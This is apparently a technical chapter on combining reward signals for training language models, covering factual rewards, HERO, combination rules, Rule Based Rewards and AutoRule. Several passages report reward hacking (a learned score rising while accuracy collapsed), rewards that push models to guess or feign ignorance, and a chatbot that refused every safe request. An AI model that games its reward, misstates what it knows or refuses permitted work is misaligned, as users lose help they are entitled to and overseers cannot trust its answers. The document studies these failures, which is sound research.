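Wang and colleagues call this a soft combination because an answer with an unsupported sentence still gets credit for what it covers. But such an answer scores at most 0.5, and an answer with no unsupported sentence scores at least 0.5. The full account of Amundsen's expedition, with its three false claims, would therefore score lower than the brief answer even if it covered every key point. Coverage matters most when the sampled answers all pass the factual check or all fail it.

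The team, from Peking University and Xiaomi, trained two models on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. The table gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, the average coverage, and the win rate in creative writing against a fixed opponent. The factual tests don't involve creative writing, so the last column shows how the training affected other tasks.

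| Model and reward | Fully supported (%) | Coverage (%) | Creative writing wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 20.8 |
| G only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| G, detail and preference | 30.8 | 41.8 | 20.6 |
| G and key points | 25.8 | 48.0 | 18.0 |
| G, key points and preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 29.2 |
| Key points only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 4.6 |
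| G only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| G, detail and preference | 49.6 | 22.3 | 2.4 |
| G and key points | 49.9 | 45.7 | 2.8 |
| G, key points and preference | 38.2 | 46.1 | 5.8 |
| Key points only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 5.6 |

Rewarding only the absence of unsupported sentences made both models cover less and write worse. Early in training, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the team added a penalty for very short ones. The number of factual sentences per answer still fell from 19.4 to 8.6 by the end. Rewarding only key points produced the best coverage but also the most unsupported answers.

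The key points helped the DeepSeek model most. They doubled its coverage compared with the reward for detail and preference, at almost the same level of support. Adding the preference term to the key points, at a weight of only 0.1, raised the creative writing score of both models. Support also fell by nearly 12 points for the DeepSeek model, but did not fall for Qwen.

Wang and colleagues adapted Chen's reward for the detail and preference rows, so those rows don't test the original directly. Their version replaces the precision fraction with the all-or-nothing G and gives detail a weight of 0.1, which Chen's main model doesn't use. With its three errors, the full account keeps most of its reward under Chen's version but loses the whole factual term under Wang's.

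*Eat Your Precision* (2026) provides further evidence against rewarding key points alone. It reports that models trained to cover as many rubric points as possible wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and false content. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, such a model won 22.1% of comparisons with the same model without this training. A reward that also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct raised the win rate to 74.1%, with similar coverage of the rubric.

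### When the fact checker is wrong

All of these rewards depend on the checker, which most often errs by rejecting true claims. Two members of Amatya's team independently labeled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore gives a claim without evidence the same label as a false one, so a model can lose reward for a true but obscure fact. Over many updates, this could teach the model to prefer facts that are easy to find online.

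Factual precision scores depend heavily on the evidence used to check claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Splitting an answer into claims adds more noise. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, and both labelers judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. If a checker finds 20 claims in an answer and 3 are false, precision is 85%. Dividing the true statements more finely to get 30 claims raises precision to 90%, though the answer hasn't changed.

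Language models also disagree about whether a sentence is supported. Wang and colleagues had two models judge biographies that the DeepSeek model wrote from memory after training on G, detail and preference. One rated 15.6% of them fully supported, and the other 41.4%.

Some rewards are designed to limit the damage. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score a sentence in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, so missing evidence doesn't count as falsehood. *FARCA* (2026) weights each fact's score by its reliability. KLCF leaves undecided claims out of the truthfulness model's training data.

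### What "I don't know" should earn

A refusal scores very differently under these rewards. The factual terms in Chen's formula and in KLCF give it 0, because it makes no claims. Wang's G gives it the full 1 if it is long enough to avoid the penalty for short answers, because it contains no unsupported sentences.

If a refusal scores 0, a model can raise its reward by guessing. In Chen's formula, even an answer with one true claim and nine false ones scores 1/11, or about 0.09. Amatya's short training run is consistent with this. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, the original Llama model declined to answer 81.2% of the time, and the model trained with Chen's reward declined 41.4% of the time. Correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%, so wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. On TruthfulQA, however, the trained model declined more often than the original, so the reward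 doesn't always reduce refusals.

A penalty for wrong answers can make refusing worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c · (1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 only if

c < p / (1 − p).

They tested the rule on grade-school maths with a small Qwen model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the limit at about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the problems, although it had been able to solve most of them. With a penalty of about 3, slightly over the limit, the model kept answering in the one run they tried. This is probably because p, the model's accuracy when it answers, can rise during training. If it rises enough before the model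 has given up answering, the limit moves above the penalty.

Training can therefore make the model dishonest in two ways: it may give answers it has no good reason to believe if the penalty for wrong answers is too low, or claim not to know things it does know if the penalty is too high. KnowRL, another method in Amatya's comparison, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds sure. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, training collapsed into refusals when they used the published learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning.

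These experiments used questions with one short answer. In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in each claim and removes the low-confidence claims before a judge sees the answer. A penalty on individual claims would be harder to set than one on maths answers, because a maths problem has a known solution. If a third of the claims that a checker rejects are true, as in the VeriScore audit, a heavier penalty would also discourage the model from making true claims.

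## HERO: keeping the learned score within limits set by the checker

Maths problems with known answers make rewards easier to compare, because a program can grade most of the results. Tao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained models on such problems with a learned score alone, a checker alone, and both together. The experiments on RewardAgent, Ai2's constraint training and Chen's factual reward each left out one of these three setups. Tao's team released its method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), in October 2025, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

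The study covers only mathematical answers. Its learned score comes from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on whether solutions are correct rather than on human preferences. Both parts of HERO's reward are therefore meant to measure correctness, and the results don't cover preference models that favor a warm tone or bold type. The results are still useful because they directly compare each signal alone with the combination.

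### Two signals with opposite errors

In the team's tests, the more flexible matching program missed some correct answers but accepted no incorrect ones, while AceMath often accepted incorrect ones. The program correctly classified 83.7% of the 750 answers, compared with 75.6% for AceMath at its best threshold. These results support using the program to decide which answers count as correct and AceMath only for finer distinctions.

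The 68.4% recall applies only to the version of the program in verl, a software package for reinforcement learning. The separate Math-Verify library accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers. In one example, the solution correctly gave the whole numbers from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14, but put them in two boxes instead of one. Only the verl version accepted it. Tao and colleagues name the verl version in their results table and the library in their appendix, so it's unclear which one supplied the training rewards. If it was the library, the learned score had to make up for many more rejected correct answers.

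### Separate ranges for passing and failing answers

HERO sorts the answers to a prompt by the checker's verdict and rescales the learned scores separately among those that passed and those that failed. For each answer it computes

s = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score + ε),

where the lowest and highest scores come from answers to the same prompt with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

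- −α + 2α · s if the answer fails,
- 1 − β + 2β · s if the answer passes.

Failing answers therefore score between −α and α, and passing answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for training problems that are easy to verify and 0.1 for the others.

The table applies the rule to four answers with invented AceMath scores, using 0.05 for both settings. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages.

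| Answer | Checker | AceMath score | HERO reward | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 6 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| B | Pass | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | Fail | 8 | 0.05 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| D | Fail | −1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.09 |

If a developer added the AceMath score to a 1 or 0 from the checker, answer C would score highest, with 8. Answer B would get 3, less than the group's average of 4.25, so training would make B less likely even though it is correct. HERO avoids this by limiting how much C can gain from its high AceMath score.

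Every passing answer outranks every failing one as long as α + β is less than 1. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it allows each value to be as high as 1. If both were 0.6, a failing answer could score 0.6 and a passing one 0.4. At the values the team used, the two ranges are at least 0.8 apart.

The limit also applies when the checker is wrong. If C is correct but the checker rejects it because of its awkward format, HERO still trains the model against C, only slightly less than the checker alone would.

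When only one answer passes, its score is both the lowest and highest in its class, so the formula gives s = 0 and a reward of 1 − β, here 0.95, whether AceMath scored the answer 9 or −9. This does little harm, because the answer still ranks far above the failing ones. If B had also failed, with a score of 3, A's advantage would be 1.73, the same as with the checker alone.

Rescaling also discards the size of the differences between scores. Unless their scores are identical or nearly so, two passing answers get 0.95 and 1.05, even if AceMath scored them 6.0 and 6.1.

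*PRISM* (2026) applies a similar principle to choosing among finished solutions. A language model labels each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and also judges the final answer. The step labels can change the ranking among solutions whose final answers received the same judgment, but they can't override that judgment.

### Learning when every answer gets the same verdict

HERO makes the most difference when the answers to a prompt all pass or all fail, because the checker then gives GRPO no training signal. This is common on very easy and very hard problems. HERO's main experiments sampled a group of eight answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight answers pass in about 66% of groups, and if it solves the problem 5% of the time, all eight fail equally often. At a success rate of 50%, the answers all pass or all fail in fewer than 1% of groups.

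Suppose four answers all fail and AceMath scores them 8, 3, 1 and −1. Their HERO rewards all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO magnifies these small differences into advantages of 1.57, 0.07, −0.52 and −1.12. The highest-scoring failure gets almost as large an advantage as the only passing answer in a group of four would, and reducing α wouldn't change this.

If the top answer is correct but the checker couldn't read its format, HERO recovers a success that the checker missed. If the answer is wrong but looks convincing, training reinforces the mistake. This risk is smaller when all the answers pass, because AceMath then ranks only solutions that are probably correct.

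Tao and colleagues give some evidence that AceMath's scores are informative. At one point in training, they took groups containing both passing and failing answers and measured how often a passing answer scored higher than a failing one. The median was 92% and the mean 79%, but in 13.7% of groups the scores were close to random. However, HERO leaves separating passing from failing answers to the checker and needs AceMath to rank the failing answers among themselves, which this test didn't measure.

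Other systems address the same problem. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the ordinary GRPO advantages when the verdicts differ and uses a learned score for the individual steps only when every solution fails. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adjusts the rewards of software repair attempts that have the same test result, since two failed attempts can differ greatly in how well they diagnosed the bug.

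### A weight for each prompt

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much AceMath's scores vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt and σ̄ is a running average over prompts, the weight is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))).

The main text gives w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main text's values, a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The weight rises to 1.99 if σ is one point above the average and falls to 0.51 if it is one point below, so most prompts may get a weight close to the minimum or maximum. Tao and colleagues intend the weighting to emphasize difficult prompts, but AceMath's scores could also vary because the answers differ in style.

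As published, the formula's weight has no effect on standard GRPO's advantages, because it multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same amount and the advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. For the four answers in the table, a weight of 1.88 would raise A's reward from 1.05 to 1.97 and leave its advantage at 1.09. The weight can matter only if the training code applies it after computing the advantages, or leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The paper calls this step "advantage reweighting", so the code may apply the weight to the advantages, but the equation applies it to the reward.

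### Results with Qwen3 4B

Tao and colleagues built the training sets by generating solutions to 40,000 problems and running the checker on them. The easy-to-verify set has 2,000 problems sampled from those whose solutions passed, and the hard-to-verify set has 2,000 sampled from those whose solutions failed. A mixed set has 1,000 of each kind. A solution can fail because its answer is wrong or because its format is awkward, so the hard-to-verify set probably includes some problems that are hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

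The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 correct solutions that the model itself had written, then trained it with each reward. A program can check the answers on four of the tests (MATH500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad). Answers on the other two, HardVerify-Math (the 250 problems from the error measurements) and TextBookReasoning (about 750 problems), are harder to verify, so GPT-4o compared each one with the known solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

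| Training problems | Reward | Average of four easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math | TextBookReasoning | Average of two hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | – | 48.2 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | AceMath alone | 56.4 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 |
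| Hard to verify | AceMath alone | 55.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Checker alone | 47.4 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | AceMath alone | 55.1 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Checker alone | 56.1 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 71.4 | 56.7 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. When trained on easy-to-verify problems, it beat the checker alone by 3.7 points on the easy-to-verify tests and by 9.2 on the others. The 9.2-point lead depends partly on HardVerify-Math, which has a third as many problems as TextBookReasoning but counts as much in the average. Weighting every problem equally would reduce the lead to about 7.7 points, which is still large.

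Adding the learned score also helped the model pass the checker more often during this training. In the training curves that Tao and colleagues added for the conference version, the average checker reward after 300 steps was about 0.63 with the checker alone and 0.75 to 0.78 with HERO.

The gains were much smaller with the hard-to-verify problems, although the learned score should help most where the checker often fails. Tao and colleagues explain that the checker rejected every answer to many of these problems. In those cases HERO's reward depends entirely on AceMath, so it makes sense that HERO beat AceMath alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points.

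This explanation doesn't fit the results for the second model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. HERO again had the highest average in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.6 points, but its largest leads came from the hard-to-verify training problems.

HERO didn't get the highest score on every test. After training on hard-to-verify problems, Qwen scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math with HERO and 59.2 with AceMath alone, a difference of less than one problem. After training on easy-to-verify problems, OctoThinker did clearly worse on the same test with HERO (28.4) than with AceMath alone (29.6) or the checker alone (31.6).

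### Errors in the published results

Two of the AceMath rows probably contain a copying error. The model trained on hard-to-verify problems and the one trained on mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy-to-verify tests (79.6, 58.8, 39.9 and 42.1), but different scores on the other two tests. Two separate training runs would hardly ever match so exactly, so at least one set of four scores is doubtful, as is HERO's lead over AceMath in that setting. The results for training on easy-to-verify problems aren't affected.

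The text also wrongly states that training Qwen with the checker alone lowered its score on hard-to-verify tests to 47.4. In the table, 47.4 is the average on the easy-to-verify tests, down from 48.2 before training. The score on the hard-to-verify tests rose from 47.1 to 54.2. The conference version has the same mistake.

AceMath's 79.6% on MATH500 in the results table may have been measured before training collapsed, in which case the comparison favors AceMath. In a separate experiment with the same reward and kind of training data, training with AceMath alone on hard-to-verify problems led to severe reward hacking. The average AceMath score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

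### A language model as the checker

HERO's lead over training with a checker alone shrinks when the checker can read more answer formats. Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen with verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to act as the checker. With easy-to-verify training problems, the trained model scored 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1 for the matching program and 66.3 for HERO. With mixed problems, it scored 63.3, which was 0.8 points below HERO, and did slightly better than HERO on TextBookReasoning.

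A better checker could therefore produce much of HERO's gain on these tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports this, as it found that a strong language-model checker matters more in training when the answers are harder to verify. Tao and colleagues didn't combine a language-model checker with HERO's ranges, so it's unclear how much AceMath would still add.

### Why simple blending failed

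Tao and colleagues also report an appendix experiment that used a weighted blend of the checker's verdict and AceMath's score, training on easy-to-verify problems. The table compares the blend with each signal alone. The last column covers only HardVerify-Math, so HERO's score there is 73.2 rather than the two-test average of 66.3.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
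| AceMath alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Blend, checker weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Blend, checker weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Blend, checker weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best blend beat the checker alone by only 0.4 points on each measure, so adding AceMath this way brought practically no benefit. With a weight of 0.9 on the checker, the model should have done about as well as with the checker alone, but on the easy-to-verify tests it did worse than with either signal alone. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this.

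The scale of the scores could also explain the failure. Tao and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled AceMath's scores before blending. If they used the raw scores with equal weights, then in the earlier example answer C, which failed the check, would get 4 points, and answer A, which passed, would get 3.5. *FLOORA* (2026) describes this problem in a model for architectural design. Without rescaling, the learned score reached 28.7, while the check of geometric correctness, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.38 over three training runs. Moderate rescaling gave consistently strong results on the checks.

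HERO shrinks the learned scores and rescales them separately for passing and failing answers. The experiment shows that the choice of combination rule can determine whether a second signal helps. It doesn't show whether the separation matters, because that would require testing a blend with scores on the same small scale but without separating passing from failing answers.

### What each part contributes

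The remaining experiments also used Qwen and mostly easy-to-verify training problems. Their scores on hard-to-verify problems again come only from HardVerify-Math. The conference version by Tao and colleagues gives the full results for applying the learned score to only some answers.

| Answers that the learned score separates | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
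| Passing answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Failing answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Separating the failing answers helped about twice as much as separating the passing ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that failures provide richer information because solutions can go wrong in many ways. The failing group may also include correct answers that the checker rejected.

Widening the ranges by raising α and β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the easy-to-verify average from 62.0 to 59.4 and the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 68.6. With mixed training problems, 0.1 worked best, giving 58.8 and 71.4. The main results use these same test scores, so the team may have chosen the ranges based on them. That would favor HERO slightly, but even its worst range beat the checker alone in both settings.

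Removing the prompt weights lowered the scores to 60.8 and 69.4. If the code follows the published equation and uses standard GRPO, the weights cancel and this difference must be due to chance. Replacing AceMath with a version about ten times as large raised the first score to 62.8 but lowered the second to 71.4, so a larger reward model brought no clear benefit.

None of these comparisons shows how much the results would change if the team repeated the training. The easy-to-verify scores average eight samples from each trained model, but this only reduces the noise in testing. HERO's 12.2-point lead over the checker on HardVerify-Math is probably too large to be chance, given a standard error of about 3 points for each score. Differences of one or two points between versions of HERO are much less certain. The results also come from HERO's own developers, so an independent replication would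 help.

### Applying the rule outside maths

Open-ended requests need a learned score more than maths does. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that when the training prompts were maths problems, replacing the checker with a reward model made little difference, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 29.9 for the checker and 34.3 for the reward model. With chat prompts and the reward model, the score reached 61.2. Each model was trained with only one kind of reward, so the comparison doesn't test a combination.

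*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines several signals for open-ended requests. Programs check hard constraints, a rubric covers the prompt's other requirements, and a global score rates the answer as a whole. The paper includes the global score because an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor overall.

Tao and colleagues suggest that code tests, format constraints or a language model with a rubric could replace the checker for open-ended requests, but they don't claim that HERO already works there. HERO depends on a checker that rarely accepts a bad answer, and constraint checks often accept bad answers. In Ai2's flower shop example, the answer made of repeated keywords passes every check, so HERO would give it at least 0.95 even if the preference model gave it the lowest possible score. A proper solution that left out one required word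 would fail and get at most 0.05.

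## The combination rules compared on the same answers

The combined rewards described so far were studied with different models, prompts and tests, so we can't tell from their results how much the combination rule matters. Applying the rules to the same answers makes their differences easier to see. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a prompt that has one check. The preference scores are invented and use a scale where 7 is about average, as with Ai2's reward model.

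| Answer | Preference score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Pass |
| B | 5 | Pass |
| C | 9.5 | Fail |
| D | 3 | Fail |

C is the answer people would like best, but it fails the check. A is nearly as well liked and passes.

### What each rule rewards

The simplest rule adds the preference score to the check result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Another version first rescales the preference scores to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range, here 6.5. Ai2's rule adds 1 to a passing answer that scores above 7 and subtracts 0.5 from any other passing answer. HERO keeps failing answers within 0.05 of 0 and passing answers within 0.05 of 1. The product rule multiplies the rescaled preference score by the check result.

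| Rule | A | B | C | D | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 9 | 6 | 9.5 | 3 | C |
| Sum after rescaling | 1.77 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| Ai2's threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| HERO | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | A |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | A |

The raw sum picks C because C leads A by 1.5 preference points, more than the one point A gets for passing the check. Rescaling shrinks that lead to 0.23, so A wins unless the developer weights the check below about 0.23. This limit depends on the other answers in the group. Without D, the preference scores would cover a smaller range, C's lead would be 0.33, and a weight of 0.3 would no longer be enough for A to win. If D had scored −10, a weight of 0.08 would be enough.

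The product can fail to rank a passing answer above the failures, which all get 0. Raw preference scores can be negative, so a passing answer that scored −2 would keep that score and rank below every failure. Rescaling prevents this, but the lowest-scoring answer then always gets 0. If B had scored 2 instead of 5, it would have tied with C and D even though it passed.

In best-of-n selection, only the top answer matters, so four of the five rules give the same result here. Training uses all four answers, and the rules differ more. These are the GRPO advantages:

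| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Raw sum | 0.82 | −0.34 | 1.01 | −1.49 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1.16 | 0.44 | −0.03 | −1.57 |
| Ai2's threshold | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| HERO | 1.09 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Product | 1.59 | 0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The raw sum is the only rule that reinforces C, the failing answer. The other rules disagree most about B, which passes but has a low preference score. HERO reinforces B almost as strongly as A, while Ai2's threshold makes B slightly less likely. Which is better depends on what the check measures. If it compares a maths answer with the known solution, B is probably a correct but clumsy solution and worth reinforcing. If it only counts keywords, B could be just a string of keywords, and a developer would want training to discourage it.

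### When the checker wrongly rejects an answer

Now suppose C is correct and should win, but the checker failed it by mistake, perhaps because it couldn't parse the format. The raw sum picks C, but it would also pick C if C were wrong. The rescaled sum picks C only if the check's weight is below 0.23. Ai2's rule, HERO and the product can't pick C as long as A is in the group.

The rules differ if the checker also rejects A and B. HERO and both sums then rank C first, because the preference score decides among answers with the same verdict. Ai2's rule and the product give all four answers 0, so best-of-n has to choose at random and GRPO gets no training signal. These two rules avoid rewarding C for its high preference score if it is incorrect, but they fail to favor it if the checker rejected it by mistake.

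The share of rejected answers that are actually correct depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the model is right. If 20% of answers are correct and the checker passes 90% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, only about 3% of the rejected answers are correct, so a strict rule does little harm. The strict maths program in Tao's tests passed about 10% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. With that program, about 18% of the rejected answers would be correct if the model solved 20% of the problems, and about 47% if it solved half. A developer using such a program would gain more from a better checker than from a different combination rule, since no rule in the table can reliably separate rejected correct answers from persuasive wrong ones.

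### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

Developers set most of the weights described so far by hand. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead fitted their weights to examples of good and bad answers. They started with a preference model trained only on helpfulness, so it had never learned when to refuse. They wanted the trained chatbot to decline dangerous requests politely and still answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

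The team broke the desired behavior into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model reads the answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. Further features estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. With φ_i for the value of feature i and w_i for its weight, the total reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

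R_total(x, y) = R_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · φ_i(x, y).

This has the same form as RewardAgent's reward, but Mu and colleagues chose the weights by looking at ranked answers. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of different quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with the dangerous content. The weights then minimize the average of this loss over pairs of a better and a worse answer:

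loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

The loss is 0 once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. If the preference model scores bomb-making instructions 4 and a polite refusal 1, the rules have to add at least 4 points more to the refusal than to the instructions to bring the loss to 0. The weights therefore adjust to the scale of the preference model, unlike RewardAgent's equal weights. For the four answers above, ranking every passing answer at least 1 point above every failing one would require a weight of at least 5.5 on the check, because C leads B by 4.5 points on the preference score. With a weight of 5.5, the raw sum would be 13.5 for A, 10.5 for B, 9.5 for C and 3 for D.

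Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The checker requires more resources. OpenAI's researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to refine the checker's prompts. The largest model they tried as a checker judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

Mu and colleagues compared three large chatbots, one trained with the helpfulness score alone, one with added human preference data on safety, and one with the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The F1 score combines the two percentages.

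| Training | Avoided disallowed content (%) | Answered safe requests (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score alone | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness score and rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules did clearly better than the human data, which made the chatbot refuse too often. The rules' lead over the helpfulness score alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The lead may be larger on dangerous requests. On 790 unsafe prompts taken from real chatbot conversations, 69.3% of answers contained no disallowed content with the helpfulness score alone, compared with 96.0% with the rules and 99.8% with the human data, as judged by an automatic test.

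The human data had caused an even worse problem at first, when the first chatbot trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Too few of the comparisons for safe requests ranked a refusal low, so the preference model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team had to add refusals to the data and train again. A rule that penalizes refusing a safe request applies to every answer in training, so it doesn't depend on how many examples the annotators included.

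Experiments with a smaller chatbot tested each part of the reward and two sets of hand-set weights. The hand-set weights ran from −1 for a disallowed answer to 1 for an ideal one, or from −10 to 10. All five versions had first been fine-tuned on ideal answers. (Two column headings in the paper's detailed results seem to be swapped. The table follows the paper's text.)

| Reward on safety prompts | Avoided disallowed content (%) | Answered safe requests (%) | Refusals in the ideal style (%) | F1 (%) |
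|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score alone | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 92.3 |
| Rules alone | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 92.7 |
| Both, fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 | 94.1 |
| Both, hand-set from −1 to 1 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 | 93.1 |
| Both, hand-set from −10 to 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 92.9 |

The combination's F1 score was 1.8 and 1.4 points higher than those of its two parts alone. This is one of the few tests to include all three setups, but with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points, it is only weak evidence that combining them helps. The effect on the style of refusals is much clearer. With weights from −1 to 1, the rules made the chatbot refuse more often but hardly ever in the right way, probably because the small score differences between good and bad refusals couldn't outweigh the helpfulness score. Multiplying the weights by ten fixed most of this problem but also caused more unnecessary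 refusals.

The same kind of checker produced both the training reward and the scores in this last table, though on different prompts, so its errors could favor the versions trained with rules. Fitting also requires someone to decide how answers should rank. That is fairly easy for refusals, but Mu and colleagues note that it is harder to write explicit rules for what makes an essay good.

### Equal weights for rules taken from preference data

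*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) avoids both writing the rules by hand and fitting their weights. Wang and Xiong gave 256 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain why one answer in each pair was better. The model then extracted general rules from its reasoning and merged those that overlapped, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. One of the final rules is to avoid assumptions when a request is ambiguous.

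During training, Llama 3 8B Instruct decides whether an answer satisfies each rule. The rule score is the share of rules satisfied, so every rule counts equally. The reward is

reward = preference score + 10 · rule score − 7.5,

minus the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Wang and Xiong chose 10 and −7.5 to match the size of the preference scores. Under GRPO, subtracting 7.5 from every answer makes no difference, but multiplying by 10 matters a lot. If there were 20 rules, breaking one would cost 0.5 points instead of 0.05.

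The table compares models that started from the same Llama 3 8B checkpoint and were trained with the same preference model. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The UltraFeedback score is the win rate against the starting checkpoint.

| Training | UltraFeedback (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, preference score alone | 75.9 | 15.1 | 7.68 |
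| GRPO, settings chosen to limit length | 75.9 | 16.8 | 7.40 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 76.1 | 16.2 | 7.29 |
| AutoRule | 77.2 | 21.6 | 7.85 |

AutoRule's advantage is largest on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, its whole gain came from follow-up questions, measured on only 40 test conversations. When Wang and Xiong trained on the data twice, plain GRPO's UltraFeedback win rate began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. Limiting length through the training settings also prevented the fall, but AutoRule still scored about 5 points higher than that version on AlpacaEval 2. The win-rate curves come from 128 examples per test, so small differences along them mean little.

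The scaling seems to have been essential. Without it, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 14.5% or 16.5%, depending on whether the checker also required answers to be concise, which is no better than the models trained without rules. (The paper's text and table label these two versions differently, so it's unclear which score belongs to which.) This may be because the team sampled only two answers per prompt. GRPO then gives the better answer a fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, however large the gap between their scores. The rules can therefore affect training only when they reverse the order set by the preference score. An unscaled rule score can close a preference gap of at most 1 point, while the scaled one can close a gap of 10.

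Unlike checks of facts or word counts, AutoRule's rules summarize what made people or models prefer certain answers, so they may repeat some of the preference data's biases. The checker also isn't fully consistent. Over 100 repeated judgments with random sampling, its more common verdict on a rule came up 83.6% of the time on average. The experiment shows that explicit rules can improve on a preference score, but it doesn't measure whether the answers became more accurate.

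### Giving each task one kind of reward

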